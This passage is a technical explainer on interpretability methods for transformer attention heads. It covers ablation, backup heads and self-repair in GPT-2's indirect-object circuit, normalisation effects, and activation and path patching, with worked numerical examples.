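In the first run, about 77 of the 1,000 random sets did at least as well as the chosen heads. In the larger run, which Huang had committed to reporting whatever the outcome, about 273 did. So in GPT-2 small, the evidence that the heads are specific to copying weakened with more data, though it was strong in DistilGPT2. Four of the five heads in GPT-2 small are in the first two layers, where a disturbance can affect nearly everything the model computes later. Huang used only zero ablation, so some of the damage may also come from the unnatural replacement value.

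### Damage that any disturbance would cause

Larger studies have also found components that matter but aren't specific to one task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) identified the heads and MLPs that five models relied on in each of six tasks. For most tasks, ablating these components did more damage than ablating a random set with the same number of heads and MLPs. But ablating the components identified for a different task was nearly as harmful. The average difference in accuracy between these two ablations was 0.7 percentage points with one method of selecting components and 5.4 with another. The conclusions were the same under mean ablation. Many of the shared components were MLPs, so the result is less informative about heads.

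Kousar and Zia designed a control for the size of the disturbance. Mean ablation in effect adds a vector to the residual stream, equal to the block's average output minus its actual output. They added the same vector with its entries shuffled, which causes a disturbance of the same size in the same place but unrelated to what the block computed.

In the smallest MambaVision model, the shuffled vector lowered accuracy almost exactly as much as the real ablation, with an average difference between −0.044 and 0.016 percentage points. In DeiT-Small, which uses only attention, the real ablation lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled vector, so the content of the blocks clearly mattered there. The comparison between the models is not quite even, because removing a block from MambaVision lowered accuracy only slightly.

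Even when removing a head mainly damages one task, the damage doesn't reveal what the head does. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, found that removing five heads from a Qwen model lowered the log-probability of right answers to clock-time problems by 1.875, against at most 0.486 for any other kind of problem. To test whether the leading head carries an instruction to add or subtract, Quirke copied its activity from addition problems into subtraction problems. This raised the score of the answer that addition would give, but activity copied from other subtraction problems raised it slightly more, so the head was not carrying a specific instruction to add.

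### A procedure for ablating a head

1. Replace the head's output before the output projection. Check in the code that the other heads' blocks stay unchanged and that removing the intervention restores the original output exactly.
2. Measure the effect with the logit difference or the log-probability of the right answer, and report accuracy alongside it.
3. Use a replacement that the model could plausibly produce, such as an average over texts with the same structure that lack the information under test. Repeat the experiment with resample ablation, and investigate any head for which the two disagree.
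4. Compare the head with many others from the same layer, or a set of heads with sets of the same size and layers. Matching the number of heads alone is not enough, because heads in different layers differ in how much damage they do. Then repeat the measurement on a different task, if the claim is that the head serves one task in particular.
5. Choose the heads on one set of examples and report their effects on another. When Michel and colleagues chose the best head in each layer on separate data, the share of the translation model's layers that could manage with one head was only half.

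## Backup heads, redundancy and compensation after ablation

A researcher can ablate a head correctly and still underestimate what it does, because the rest of the model may compensate for the loss. To check whether they had missed any heads that copy "Mary" to the output, Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once. To their surprise, the model still did the task, and the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, from 3.56 to about 3.4.

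There are at least three possible explanations for a result like this. Other heads may have been doing the same job all along, which is redundancy in the ordinary sense. They may have started doing the job when the name movers stopped. Or heads that had been lowering the score of the right name may have stopped lowering it. Suppose head A adds 2 to the logit difference and the rest of the model adds 1. What happens when a researcher removes A depends on another head, B:

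| What B does | B's contribution before | B's contribution after | Logit difference before | Logit difference after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same job as A all along | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Takes over when A is gone | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Opposes A, and stops when A is gone | −2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If B does the same job all along, the model still chooses the right name without A, so its accuracy doesn't change, but the logit difference falls. Even the logit difference can stay the same if A and B both feed a later head that needs only one of them. If B takes over or stops opposing A when A is removed, the logit difference doesn't change, although A's direct effect was 2.

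### The eight backup heads

After removing the name movers, Wang and colleagues repeated their search for heads that directly affect the output. They used the term "backup name mover heads" for eight heads that had no other role in their account and whose effect was above 2 per cent, a cut-off they describe as arbitrary.

The eight heads had behaved quite differently from one another in the intact model. Four of them (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) resembled name movers in where they attended and what they wrote. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attended equally to "Mary" and the first "John" and copied both names. Head 11.2 attended more to the first "John" and raised its score, and 9.7 attended to the second "John". A reader who saw only the attention maps might have guessed that 10.10 could replace a name mover, but would hardly have guessed that 11.2 would help replace one.

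Two of the eight backup heads, 9.0 and 9.7, cannot have compensated for the ablation. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so the outputs of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 cannot reach them, and the third name mover, 10.0, is in a later layer. The outputs of 9.0 and 9.7 were therefore exactly the same before and after the ablation. If their measured effect on the model's output grew, later components or the final normalisation must have caused the increase. The name "backup" is misleading for these two heads, which are better described as redundant.

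The ablation also weakened the negative name movers, and the effect of head 10.7 on the logit difference became positive. This head lowers the score of a word that the model is already predicting, so it had less to suppress once the name movers had stopped predicting "Mary".

McDougall and colleagues measured how much this matters by comparing the direct contribution of every head after the ablated name movers to the logit difference, before and after the ablation. A head that went from −1 to −0.2, for example, would count as 0.8 of repair. They divided each head's change by the total change for all the later heads. The 39 per cent of self-repair mentioned earlier is the combined share of the two negative heads, and nearly all of it comes through copy suppression.

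When the name movers write "Mary", the negative heads attend more to that name and the backup heads attend less. Removing the name movers makes the negative heads suppress "Mary" less and the backup heads copy it more. McDougall and colleagues removed the part of the name movers' output that directly raises the score of "Mary", and fed the remainder into the queries of later heads. Most backup heads contributed about as much as before, so something else in the name movers' output must inhibit them, but it is still unclear what.

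Negative heads also compensate for each other. When head 10.7 lowers a word's score, head 11.10 has less to suppress, so removing 10.7 makes 11.10 suppress more. Ablating 10.7 alone therefore tends to understate how strongly it suppresses a prediction.

### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues guessed that models develop backup heads because of dropout, even though heads are not ablated in normal use. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random parts of a network at each step, which discourages dependence on any single component.

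McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a model trained without dropout. They studied a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family as it completed 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated a whole attention layer by replacing its output with its output on other prompts, and measured how much each layer directly added to the score of the model's top answer before and after. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made layer 20 contribute much more, while the contributions of the other attention layers barely changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

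In the intact model, several late MLPs lowered the score of the top answer, and they lowered it less after the attention layer that promoted it was ablated. This weaker suppression compensated for the ablation alongside the takeover by other attention layers. The takeover was more prominent after ablations early in the network. By layer 23 of 32, nearly all the compensation came from the MLPs.

At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score, so removing a layer that directly added 2 to the top answer's score would lower that score by only about 0.6. For most prompts and layers, the direct effect was larger than the total effect. McGrath and colleagues had expected the reverse, because ablating a layer removes its direct contribution and may also disrupt whatever depends on it.

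The experiment shows that compensation can develop without dropout, but dropout may still have strengthened it in GPT-2. McDougall and colleagues found weaker copy suppression in Pythia, a family of open research models trained without dropout. But unlike GPT-2, Pythia also uses separate matrices to read tokens and to score them, so dropout may not explain the difference. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself may occasionally break components, which would reward a model for having replacements.

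### Measuring self-repair

The Chinchilla experiment removed whole layers and used only one type of prompt. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads while models read ordinary text. They defined self-repair as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the score of the correct next token after the ablation, and ΔDE is the change in the head's own direct effect. For example, suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's score. Without later compensation, removing it should lower the score by 0.5. If the score falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

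The formula measures the size of the compensation but not its source. In the table with heads A and B, self-repair is 2 both when B takes over and when B stops opposing. It is zero when B does the same job all along, because B's contribution never changes.

Rushing and Nanda resample-ablated heads in several model families, using a million tokens for many of the experiments. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete, so removing them still lowered the score a little. Compensation for a single head also varied greatly, from almost none on one token to more than the head's own contribution on another, where the model predicted better without the head. One head in Pythia-410M had substantial direct effects that were not clearly related to the effects of removing it.

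McGrath and colleagues found a much more consistent relation at some layers. At layer 23 of the Chinchilla model, the layer's direct effect accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in how much later layers compensated. The difference may come from the narrower set of prompts, ablating a whole layer, or choosing the layer where the relation was strongest.

Part of the compensation came from individual neurons in the last MLP. These erasure neurons lower the score of the token that the head promotes, and they lower it less when the head is ablated. For one head in Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons in each MLP, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10 per cent of the head's direct effect in more than 40 per cent of the cases examined. But the neurons responsible change with the text. In the smallest Pythia model that Rushing and Nanda tested, no neuron was among the ten strongest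 on more than 16 per cent of tokens. Many other neurons shifted slightly in both directions, and much of that movement cancelled out.

Rushing and Nanda also offer a speculative explanation for backup heads, which they call iterative inference. On this hypothesis, backup heads are ordinary name movers, which copy a name when something in the residual stream indicates that this is needed. Usually an earlier head has already copied the name and marked the task as done, so the backup heads don't copy it. If a researcher ablates the earlier head, the mark never appears and a later head copies the name instead. In support of this, they observed that backup heads sometimes move names in ordinary text with nothing ablated, and that backup heads began moving names when they received the residual stream that the name movers normally read.

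### How normalisation can look like repair

Some self-repair involves no response from any later head or neuron. Before a model converts the final residual stream into scores, it divides the stream by a number S that is proportional to its length. Leaving aside fixed adjustments that Rushing and Nanda fold into the weights, the score of a token is

logit = (r · u) / S

where r is the final residual stream and u is the direction for that token. Suppose a researcher ablates a head so late in the network that no other component can respond. The head's output changes by Δh, and the scaling number changes from S to S′. The new score is

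(r + Δh) · u / S′

The change in the head's direct effect, measured with the original scaling, is ΔDE = (Δh · u) / S. Subtracting the old score from the new one gives

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

If the ablation shortens the residual stream, S/S′ is greater than 1 and the first term raises any positive score. For example, suppose the ratio is 1.02, the original score is 15, and the ablation removes a head's entire direct effect of 0.5. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30, and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The score falls by only 0.21, so self-repair is 0.5 − 0.21 = 0.29. This is almost the same as the 0.3 in the earlier example, even though the outputs of all the other components are unchanged.

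Removing a head tends to shorten the residual stream because the head's output often points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream, especially when several components predict the same token. Rushing and Nanda checked this for one head in the last layer of a small Pythia model, on the 2 per cent of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The residual stream got shorter on 91 per cent of those tokens with resample ablation, 99 per cent with mean ablation and all of them with zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head in that layer sometimes raised the correct token's score, even though the head's own output had been raising that score before it was removed.

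In many layers, normalisation offset about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect, averaged over heads. This figure is rough because some of the per-token ratios were extreme, and Rushing and Nanda had to limit each one to between 0 and 100 per cent. They recommend treating the result as a sign that the offset exists. They suggest holding the normalisation scaling factor at its original value during an ablation, which removes the offset entirely.

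Using the logit difference reduces the problem but does not remove it. Normalisation multiplies the difference between two scores by the same ratio, so a ratio of 1.02 adds about 0.07 to the IOI average of 3.56 and would add 0.2 to a difference of 10. Normalisation cannot change which token has the highest score.

### Is compensation already there before the ablation?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair has a single explanation, whereas Rushing and Nanda concluded that it probably does not. In their view, some later components always oppose an earlier signal in proportion to its strength. When an ablation removes the signal, the opposition disappears too, so the model seems to have repaired itself even though nothing has switched on.

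An ordinary ablation cannot test this idea because it shows how the later component responds at only two signal levels, full and one other. Those two measurements would fit either a switch with a threshold or a proportional response. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the signal in steps. They asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true, using pairs of statements that differed in one detail. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53 to 57 per cent of the measured effect on the verdict.

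Suppose a core neuron has the value a for one statement and a′ for its partner, with a midpoint m. Ahmad and colleagues set the neuron to

v(λ) = m + λ · (a − a′) / 2

where λ is the dose. A dose of 1 is the neuron's normal value, 0 removes what distinguishes the two statements, and −1 gives the neuron its partner's value. Any replacement value v has a dose, which is λ = 2(v − m) / (a − a′).

This also lets us compare ordinary ablations. The head in the discussion of ablation methods writes 11 when the right name is "Mary" and 9 when it is "John". In a "Mary" sentence, mean ablation replaces 11 with 10, which is a dose of 0. Resample ablation gives a dose of 1 or −1, depending on the sentence drawn, and zero ablation gives a dose of −10.

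For each later component, they measured how much it supported the right verdict at each dose. They did this by replacing its activity with its value for the partner statement, under the matching dose, and recording how much of the model's preference for the right verdict was lost. Between doses of −1 and 1, the results roughly followed a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the component's contribution when the core carries no signal, and γ is how strongly it responds to the core. Ahmad and colleagues call a component a counterweight if γ is negative, meaning it contributes more as the signal weakens, and a relay if γ is positive, meaning it passes the signal on. For true statements, the fitted line for one neuron in Mistral-7B has an intercept and slope of −0.40 each. The neuron lowers support for the right verdict by 0.80 in the intact model, by 0.40 when the signal is gone, and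 by almost nothing when the signal is reversed. In an ablation study, the rise from −0.80 to −0.40 would have counted as repair.

Of the 81 later directions tested, which include single neurons and parts of attention heads, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The slopes also tended to be steeper where the later component's weights were better aligned with what the core writes, which is evidence that the connection is part of the model rather than a product of the intervention.

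There is better evidence that the response is gradual than that it is linear. Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then predicted the results at 0.5 and −0.5 with a typical error of 9 per cent of the component's range. But these doses lie between the fitted ones, and a gentle curve predicted the results better. Beyond −1 the response flattened and the line no longer predicted it.

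### Testing the linear law on the name movers

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, using name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Ten heads from the published account are in layers 10 and 11, where a change to the core can affect them. Seven of the ten followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, −0.89, about seven times that of the next head. Head 11.10 had a curved response, which became nearly straight when they also controlled 10.7.

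Only four of the original eight backup heads are among the seven, with slopes between −0.02 and −0.13. Of the other four, the core cannot reach 9.0 and 9.7, and the slopes for 10.1 and 10.6 were too close to zero to distinguish from no response. This division depends on the reference value, since all ten reachable heads passed when Ahmad and colleagues used a different one.

A negative slope does not show that a head opposes the right answer in the intact model. Suppose a head contributes nothing at a dose of 1, 0.1 at 0 and 0.2 at −1. It follows the law exactly, with an intercept of 0.1 and a slope of −0.1. Ahmad and colleagues would call this head a counterweight, but most people would say that it takes over. The law is evidence against a sudden switch, but takeover can also be gradual, so the law does not remove the difference between a backup head such as 10.10 and a negative head such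 as 10.7.

Ahmad and colleagues calculated that normalisation could explain at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation in the components they checked. This disagrees with Rushing and Nanda less than it seems to, because Ahmad and colleagues replaced one value with another, which need not reduce the norm of the residual stream, whereas deleting a component usually does. They say that their result does not carry over to deletion.

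Ahmad and colleagues also offer a possible explanation for the noise in self-repair. If each ablation delivers a different dose, compensation will vary from one text to the next even when every component follows a fixed rule. Mean ablation gave a dose outside the range from −1 to 1 for 8 per cent of sentence pairs with head 9.9, and for 40 per cent with head 9.6. The explanation is plausible, but they tested only one true-or-false task and one name task, and read the answer at a single position in each. They did not show that controlling the dose makes self-repair regular in ordinary text, where Rushing and Nanda found it noisy. They also chose directions for the true-or-false task that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood, so the proportion of counterweights may be different elsewhere.

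### Induction heads with striking maps and little effect

Induction heads have some of the most recognisable attention maps in a transformer. On a repeated sequence, their attention forms a bright diagonal stripe. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, tested how much the heads with the strongest stripes matter. (This is Richard Wang, who was not part of the IOI team.)

The test used 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. A model can predict the second half only from the first, so the difference in prediction error between the halves measures its ability to copy. In each model, Richard Wang chose the five heads with the strongest induction-like attention and replaced their outputs with averages. He also ablated a larger group that contained most or all of the five. An algorithm had selected this group from the weights alone, by finding heads well placed to exchange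 information.

| Model | Heads in the group | Copying lost without the five heads | Without the rest of the group | Without the whole group | Without random heads from the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 | 60.8% | 72.9% | 94.7% | 2.9% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 | 4.7% | 75.4% | 93.4% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 | 3.6% | 102.0% | 108.5% | 20.3% |

GPT-2 medium still copied almost perfectly after losing the five heads with the clearest induction maps. The result for GPT-2 large is similar, but the figures for its group of heads are harder to interpret because the group contains a quarter of the model's heads, removing random heads also did considerable damage, and losses above 100 per cent mean that the repeated half of the input became harder to predict than the first half. Size alone does not explain the pattern, because removing five heads from a Pythia model with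 2.8 billion parameters reduced its copying by 41.3 per cent.

The losses from removing components separately add up to less than the loss from removing them together when the components can stand in for each other, and to more when the model needs all of them, as in a chain. In GPT-2 medium, removing the five heads caused a loss of 4.7 points in the intact model but 18 points when the rest of the group was already gone, as expected if the heads are redundant.

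GPT-2 small shows both patterns. Removing the five heads and the rest of the group separately caused losses that add up to 133.7 per cent, well above the 94.7 per cent lost when all were removed together. This would happen if the five heads depended on information from the others. But the heads in the rest of the group are highly redundant with one another. Removing one head that attends to the previous token caused a loss of 1.9 per cent, and removing the other 24 caused a loss of 13.5 per cent, but removing all 25 together caused a loss of 72.9 per cent.

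Richard Wang did not measure what the surviving heads wrote before and after each ablation, so the experiment cannot show whether they had been copying all along or took over after the ablation. Ablating the top five heads may also have been too few if a dozen of GPT-2 medium's 384 heads have similar maps. Rushing and Nanda report what they call an anecdotal impression that later components do not repair the loss of induction heads. Their observation and Wang's could both be right if several induction heads work at the same time, since Rushing and Nanda's formula does not count that as repair.

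### Interpreting an ablation that changes nothing

If removing a head leaves the output unchanged, the model did not need that head's normal output for that task, given the value that replaced it and the rest of the network. The head may still have contributed in the intact run. McGrath and colleagues warn that a model may be better protected against losing its important components than its unimportant ones, in which case ranking components by the effect of ablation would be misleading about the important ones.

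A striking attention map does not settle the question. Each of these explanations fits a bright map and an ablation without effect, and each calls for a different check:

| Possible explanation | How to check |
|---|---|
| The head attends strongly but writes almost nothing | Measure its direct effect, and what it sends to later heads, in the intact model |
| Another head does the same job at the same time | Ablate the two heads separately and together |
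| A later component takes over or stops opposing | Compare every later component's direct effect before and after the ablation |
| Normalisation raises the remaining scores | Hold the scaling number at its original value |
| The replacement value still carries the information | Use a replacement from an input that lacks it |

Joint ablation is the most laborious of these checks because there are so many combinations of heads to test. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three. Wang and colleagues had to remove three name movers before they noticed the backup heads. Researchers usually need a reason to suspect a particular set of heads, and similar attention maps are one of the easiest to find.

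Complete compensation is probably uncommon outside narrow tasks. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so a head will often stand out in an ablation even when other components compensate for much of its loss. Ablation is most likely to miss important heads that fall near the researcher's threshold for importance, and heads in tasks like IOI, where compensation is nearly complete.

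## Replacing a head's activity: what patching measures

An ablation shows how well a model performs without a head's normal output. Activation patching tests more narrowly whether a head carries the difference between two particular inputs.

### Patching one pair of sentences

In this example, the clean sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The contrasting sentence, often called the corrupted one, is the same except that Mary gives the drink, so the right answer is "John".

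1. Run the clean sentence and save the output of every head.
2. Run the contrasting sentence and record the logit difference, still "Mary" minus "John".
3. Run the contrasting sentence again, but overwrite one head's output with the saved one. Let everything after that head recompute.
4. Compare the logit differences (LD) from the three runs:

share restored = (LD patched − LD contrasting) / (LD clean − LD contrasting)

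If the clean run gives 3.5, the contrasting run −3.5 and the patched run −2.1, patching the head restores 1.4 of the 7-point difference, or 20 per cent. The researcher then repeats the last two steps for the other 143 heads of GPT-2 small. The two sentences need the same number of tokens so that each position in one has a counterpart in the other.

Patching between two prompts can't detect anything the prompts have in common. Heimersheim and Nanda use the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them finds components that process which politician is named. It misses any component that represents only that the answer should be a country, even if the model could not answer without it.

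### Restoring and corrupting give different verdicts

The steps above restore clean activity in a corrupted run, which is called denoising. Researchers can also put corrupted activity into a clean run, which is called noising. Denoising tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the answer, and noising tests whether it is necessary for the answer.

Corrupting a component and restoring it can give different results. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a hypothetical mechanism that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together. If the corrupted input consists of random words, corrupting either the head or the neuron breaks the completion. Restoring the neuron repairs it, but restoring the head does not, because "Peace" is still missing. The neuron's saved activity already reflects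 the clean output of everything before it, so a late component can look sufficient even when it performs only the last step.

Redundancy makes the disagreement sharper. Suppose heads A and B feed a component C, which produces the answer. C needs clean input from both heads if it acts as an AND gate, but from only one of them if it acts as an OR gate.

| Experiment on A alone | AND gate | OR gate |
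|---|---|---|
| Corrupt A in the clean run | The answer breaks | Nothing changes, because B is still clean |
| Restore A in the corrupted run | Nothing changes, because B is still corrupted | The answer comes back |

A researcher who only corrupts would conclude that A does nothing in the OR gate, and one who only restores would conclude that A does nothing in the AND gate. Backup heads behave roughly like OR gates, although they usually replace only part of what was lost.

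Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for both patterns in GPT-2 small. They searched for the connections that matter to the IOI task, once by corrupting and once by restoring, and compared the two lists. They classed connections found only by corrupting as AND, those found only by restoring as OR, and those on both lists as "adders", whose contributions add up. As a check, they removed one or two connections into the same component. For AND gates, removing one did about as much damage as removing two. For OR gates, removing one did very little damage, and for adders, removing two did clearly more than removing one.

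In the IOI task, the OR gates almost always joined heads to which Wang and colleagues had assigned the same function, while the AND gates typically joined heads with different functions. Most automatic searches only corrupt activations, so they tend to find one head in a redundant group and drop the rest. In some methods, which one they keep depends on the order of the search.

The labels are less reliable than the reasoning used to define them. If one search keeps more connections than the other, some adders end up in the wrong class, so Chen and colleagues kept about the same number of connections in each. The proportions of the three types also changed with the search method, so they are weak evidence of how much of GPT-2 is redundant.

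### Patching the weights, the values or the whole output

Most patching experiments replace a head's whole output. A researcher can also patch only the attention weights or only the value vectors, keeping the other from the current run.

Suppose an idealised name mover gives 0.6 of its attention to the name that should come next and 0.1 to the first mention of the other name. Full attention to "Mary" would add 3 to the logit difference, and full attention to "John" would subtract 3. In the clean run, where "Mary" should come next, the head contributes 0.6 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5. The table, which leaves out the head's attention to other positions, shows what happens when a researcher copies the head's clean activity into each of two contrasting runs.

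| Contrasting sentence | Contribution before patching | Weights patched | Values patched | Whole output patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" | −1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a drink to" | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

In the first pair, the opening clauses are identical. Later words can't affect earlier positions in GPT-2, so the values at "Mary" and the first "John" are the same in both runs, and the head's output differs only because the head attends to different positions. In the second pair, the head attends to the same positions, but the names there are different. Patching the whole output gives 1.5 for both pairs, so it doesn't distinguish these two cases. Only patching the attention weights tests what an attention map shows, and the result depends on the contrasting sentence.

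When both parts differ, the separate effects need not add up to the effect of patching the whole head. With A and v for the weights and values in one run, and A′ and v′ for those in the other, the change in a position's contribution is

A′v′ − Av = (A′ − A)v + A(v′ − v) + (A′ − A)(v′ − v)

The last term appears only when both change together. Patching the weights replaces a whole row of the map, and the new row still sums to 1. This avoids the side effect of attention knockout, where blocking one cell increases the others, but the patch doesn't isolate a single cell.

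*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching*, by Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda, includes a test of this kind on the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from the repeated name. In a corrupted run, Zhang and Nanda restored only these heads' values. The share restored was 1.04, a full recovery, and the name movers' attention returned almost to its clean pattern. So the name movers' maps are a result of what earlier heads wrote, not the start of an explanation.

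### Path patching, and how it traced the IOI circuit

Ordinary patching changes everything downstream of a head, so it can't show which later component used the head's output. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two arrangements that it can't distinguish. Head A may affect the model's output only through a later component B, or A may affect it directly while B reads A's output and amplifies it.

Wang and colleagues developed path patching to separate such routes. To test whether a sender head affects, say, the queries of the name movers, they proceeded as follows:

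1. Run the original sentence and an altered one with three unrelated names, and save the activity from both.
2. Run the original again with the sender's output taken from the altered sentence and every other head frozen at its original output.
3. Record the queries that the name movers would now compute.
4. Run the original a last time with only those queries replaced, let everything after them recompute, and measure the logit difference.

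Freezing the other heads blocks every path through them. The MLPs still recompute, so the "direct" effect measured this way can include paths through MLPs, which a strictly direct effect would exclude.

They began at the output and worked backwards. Altering the path from each head to the final scores sharply lowered the logit difference for heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, the name movers, and raised it for 10.7 and 11.10, the negative name movers. They next asked what controls the name movers. These heads' values seemed to just copy names, and their keys at "Mary" come too early in the sentence to reflect much about the task, so they looked at the queries. Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, the S-inhibition heads, strongly affected those queries.

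The values mattered most for the S-inhibition heads. Tracing those values back led to the four heads that supply the position signal at the second "John". Two of these are induction heads, and tracing their keys back led to heads 2.2 and 4.11, which attend to the previous token.

In this work, path patching identified which heads mattered and through which input. The attention maps then suggested what each head might be doing, which further experiments could test. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) automates the same backward search. The method starts at the output, tests each incoming connection by patching, and repeats the process for the components behind the important connections.

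### How well the IOI circuit passed its own tests

The search produced a circuit of 26 heads, a part of the network that is supposed to account for the behaviour. Wang and colleagues set three criteria for it.

A circuit is *faithful* if it performs the task about as well as the whole model. Their circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the model's 3.56, which gives the 87 per cent reported earlier. But a simpler circuit without the backup and negative name movers fell only 0.1 short, so it is more faithful even though it omits heads known to affect the answer. Leaving out negative heads raises the logit difference, which can make up for missing positive heads. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem.

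A circuit is *complete* if it also responds to damage as the model does. Let F be the average logit difference, M the model, C the circuit and K a set of heads removed from both. The incompleteness score is

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

Suppose a model has two identical routes to the answer and a circuit includes only one. The circuit is perfectly faithful. But if that route is removed from both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails while the model still produces the answer, so the score is large.

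The IOI circuit's scores were small for random sets of heads and for whole groups such as the name movers. Wang and colleagues then searched for the most damaging sets by adding one head at a time, and found scores as high as 3.09, close to the full logit difference of 3.56. These sets mixed heads from several groups and had no obvious interpretation. The circuit therefore reproduces the model's normal behaviour much better than its behaviour when heads are damaged, and it is missing something important.

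The third criterion, *minimality*, requires every head in the circuit to affect the result once some suitable set of the others has been removed. All the heads passed, but for some the effect was only about 1 per cent of the original logit difference.

A co-author of the study later tested the circuit with a stricter method, causal scrubbing, and reported the results in an online comment. Causal scrubbing replaces activity wherever the hypothesis implies that doing so should make no difference. In the "Nobel Peace" example, the route that carries "Nobel" could receive activity from any text where "Nobel" precedes a random word, and the route that carries "Peace" could receive activity from any text where a random word precedes "Peace". If the hypothesis is right, the model should still answer "Prize".

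In the first version of the test, the MLPs could take part in every route, but only the circuit's heads kept their proper inputs, separated into queries, keys and values. The logit difference was 1.85, about 50 per cent of the original. The second version kept only direct connections between the circuit's heads, and the logit difference was 0.83, or 22 per cent. The standard deviation was 2.13 in both versions. If the results followed a bell curve, the logit difference would be negative, favouring the wrong name, in about a fifth of sentences in the first version and about a third in the second.

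These figures are compatible with the 87 per cent because the two tests differ. The earlier test replaced the excluded heads with averages and left whole heads intact, while scrubbing uses activity from other sentences and tests individual connections. The scrubbing results suggest that the circuit includes many of the right heads but captures the connections between them less accurately.

### Testing the circuit's predictions on other sentences

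An account of a mechanism should also predict what happens with new inputs. The circuit is supposed to find the repeated name and exclude it, so repeating "Mary" as well should make the model more likely to err. Wang and colleagues added a sentence about Mary, such as one saying that she had a good day, just before the sentence about John's gift. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model gave "John" a higher logit than "Mary" in 23.4 per cent of cases, up from 0.7 per cent. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent, so the added length didn't cause the errors.

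In 2026, a researcher posted a different version to an online forum, with "Mary" repeated as part of a place name: "Later, John and Mary went to Mary Park. John gave a drink to". Over 128 matched pairs, the logit difference was on average only 0.23 lower for these sentences than for sentences about places such as Cedar Park. Accuracy fell from 95.4 to 94.5 per cent.

The heads that detect repeated names responded to "Mary Park" about as strongly as to a repeated subject, with a weight of 0.53 to 0.57 on the earlier "Mary". But the S-inhibition heads mostly kept attending to the second "John". In the passages that did confuse the model, Wang and colleagues saw these heads attend to the second "Mary" too. A repeated name is evidently not enough to trigger inhibition, and grammatical role may determine which repeated name the S-inhibition heads attend to. But that explanation is based on attention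 maps, because neither study patched the heads on these sentences.

### How the contrast and the metric change the result

Even within the IOI task, different contrasting sentences test for different information. The clean sentence is again the one in which John gives Mary a drink.

| Opening names, then the giver | Right answer | What differs from the clean sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, Mary | John, the second name | The answer's identity and its position |
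| John and Mary, Mary | John, the first name | The answer's identity only |
| John and Mary, John | Mary, the second name | The answer's position only |
| Mary and John, Alice | Unclear | Whether any name occurs twice |

Zhang and Nanda found that which heads appear to matter depends on how the prompt is changed. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they replaced the second "John" with "Mary", they detected three of the four S-inhibition heads but only one of the three name movers. When they changed "Mary" and the first "John" to random names, they detected all three name movers with almost every variant of the method.

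Zhang and Nanda also tested Gaussian noise, an older way of corrupting a sentence that adds random numbers to the vectors of the important words. With noise on the second "John", head 0.10 seemed to harm the model's performance, although earlier evidence indicates that it helps. In ordinary sentences the name movers attend to one of the two names, but with noise they split their attention between both (0.26 and 0.21). Restoring the S-inhibition heads' values brought back only 0.49 of the logit difference, compared with 1.04 when the corrupted sentence used real words instead of noise. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the mechanism as well as removing information, and recommend using real words where possible.

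Whether patching detects a head can depend on the metric. In the corrupted sentences, where "Mary" replaced the second "John", the original answer had an average probability of 0.03. Patching could lower that average by no more than 0.03, and the effect of negative head 11.10, −0.022, was too small to meet the threshold. The logit difference has no such floor, and the head was clearly detectable with that metric.

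But the logit difference can give a false positive. Suppose the corrupted run scores "John" well above the other name, with a logit difference of −3.5, and a patch damages the model so badly that it scores both names equally. The logit difference rises to 0, which counts as restoring half of the clean value. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking each name's score separately to catch this.

### Patching a direction and waking a dormant pathway

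Information need not occupy a whole head or layer, so researchers also patch single directions in a component's activity. If v is a vector of length 1, the patch changes how far the activity extends along v and leaves the rest alone:

patched activity = current activity + (source · v − current · v) v

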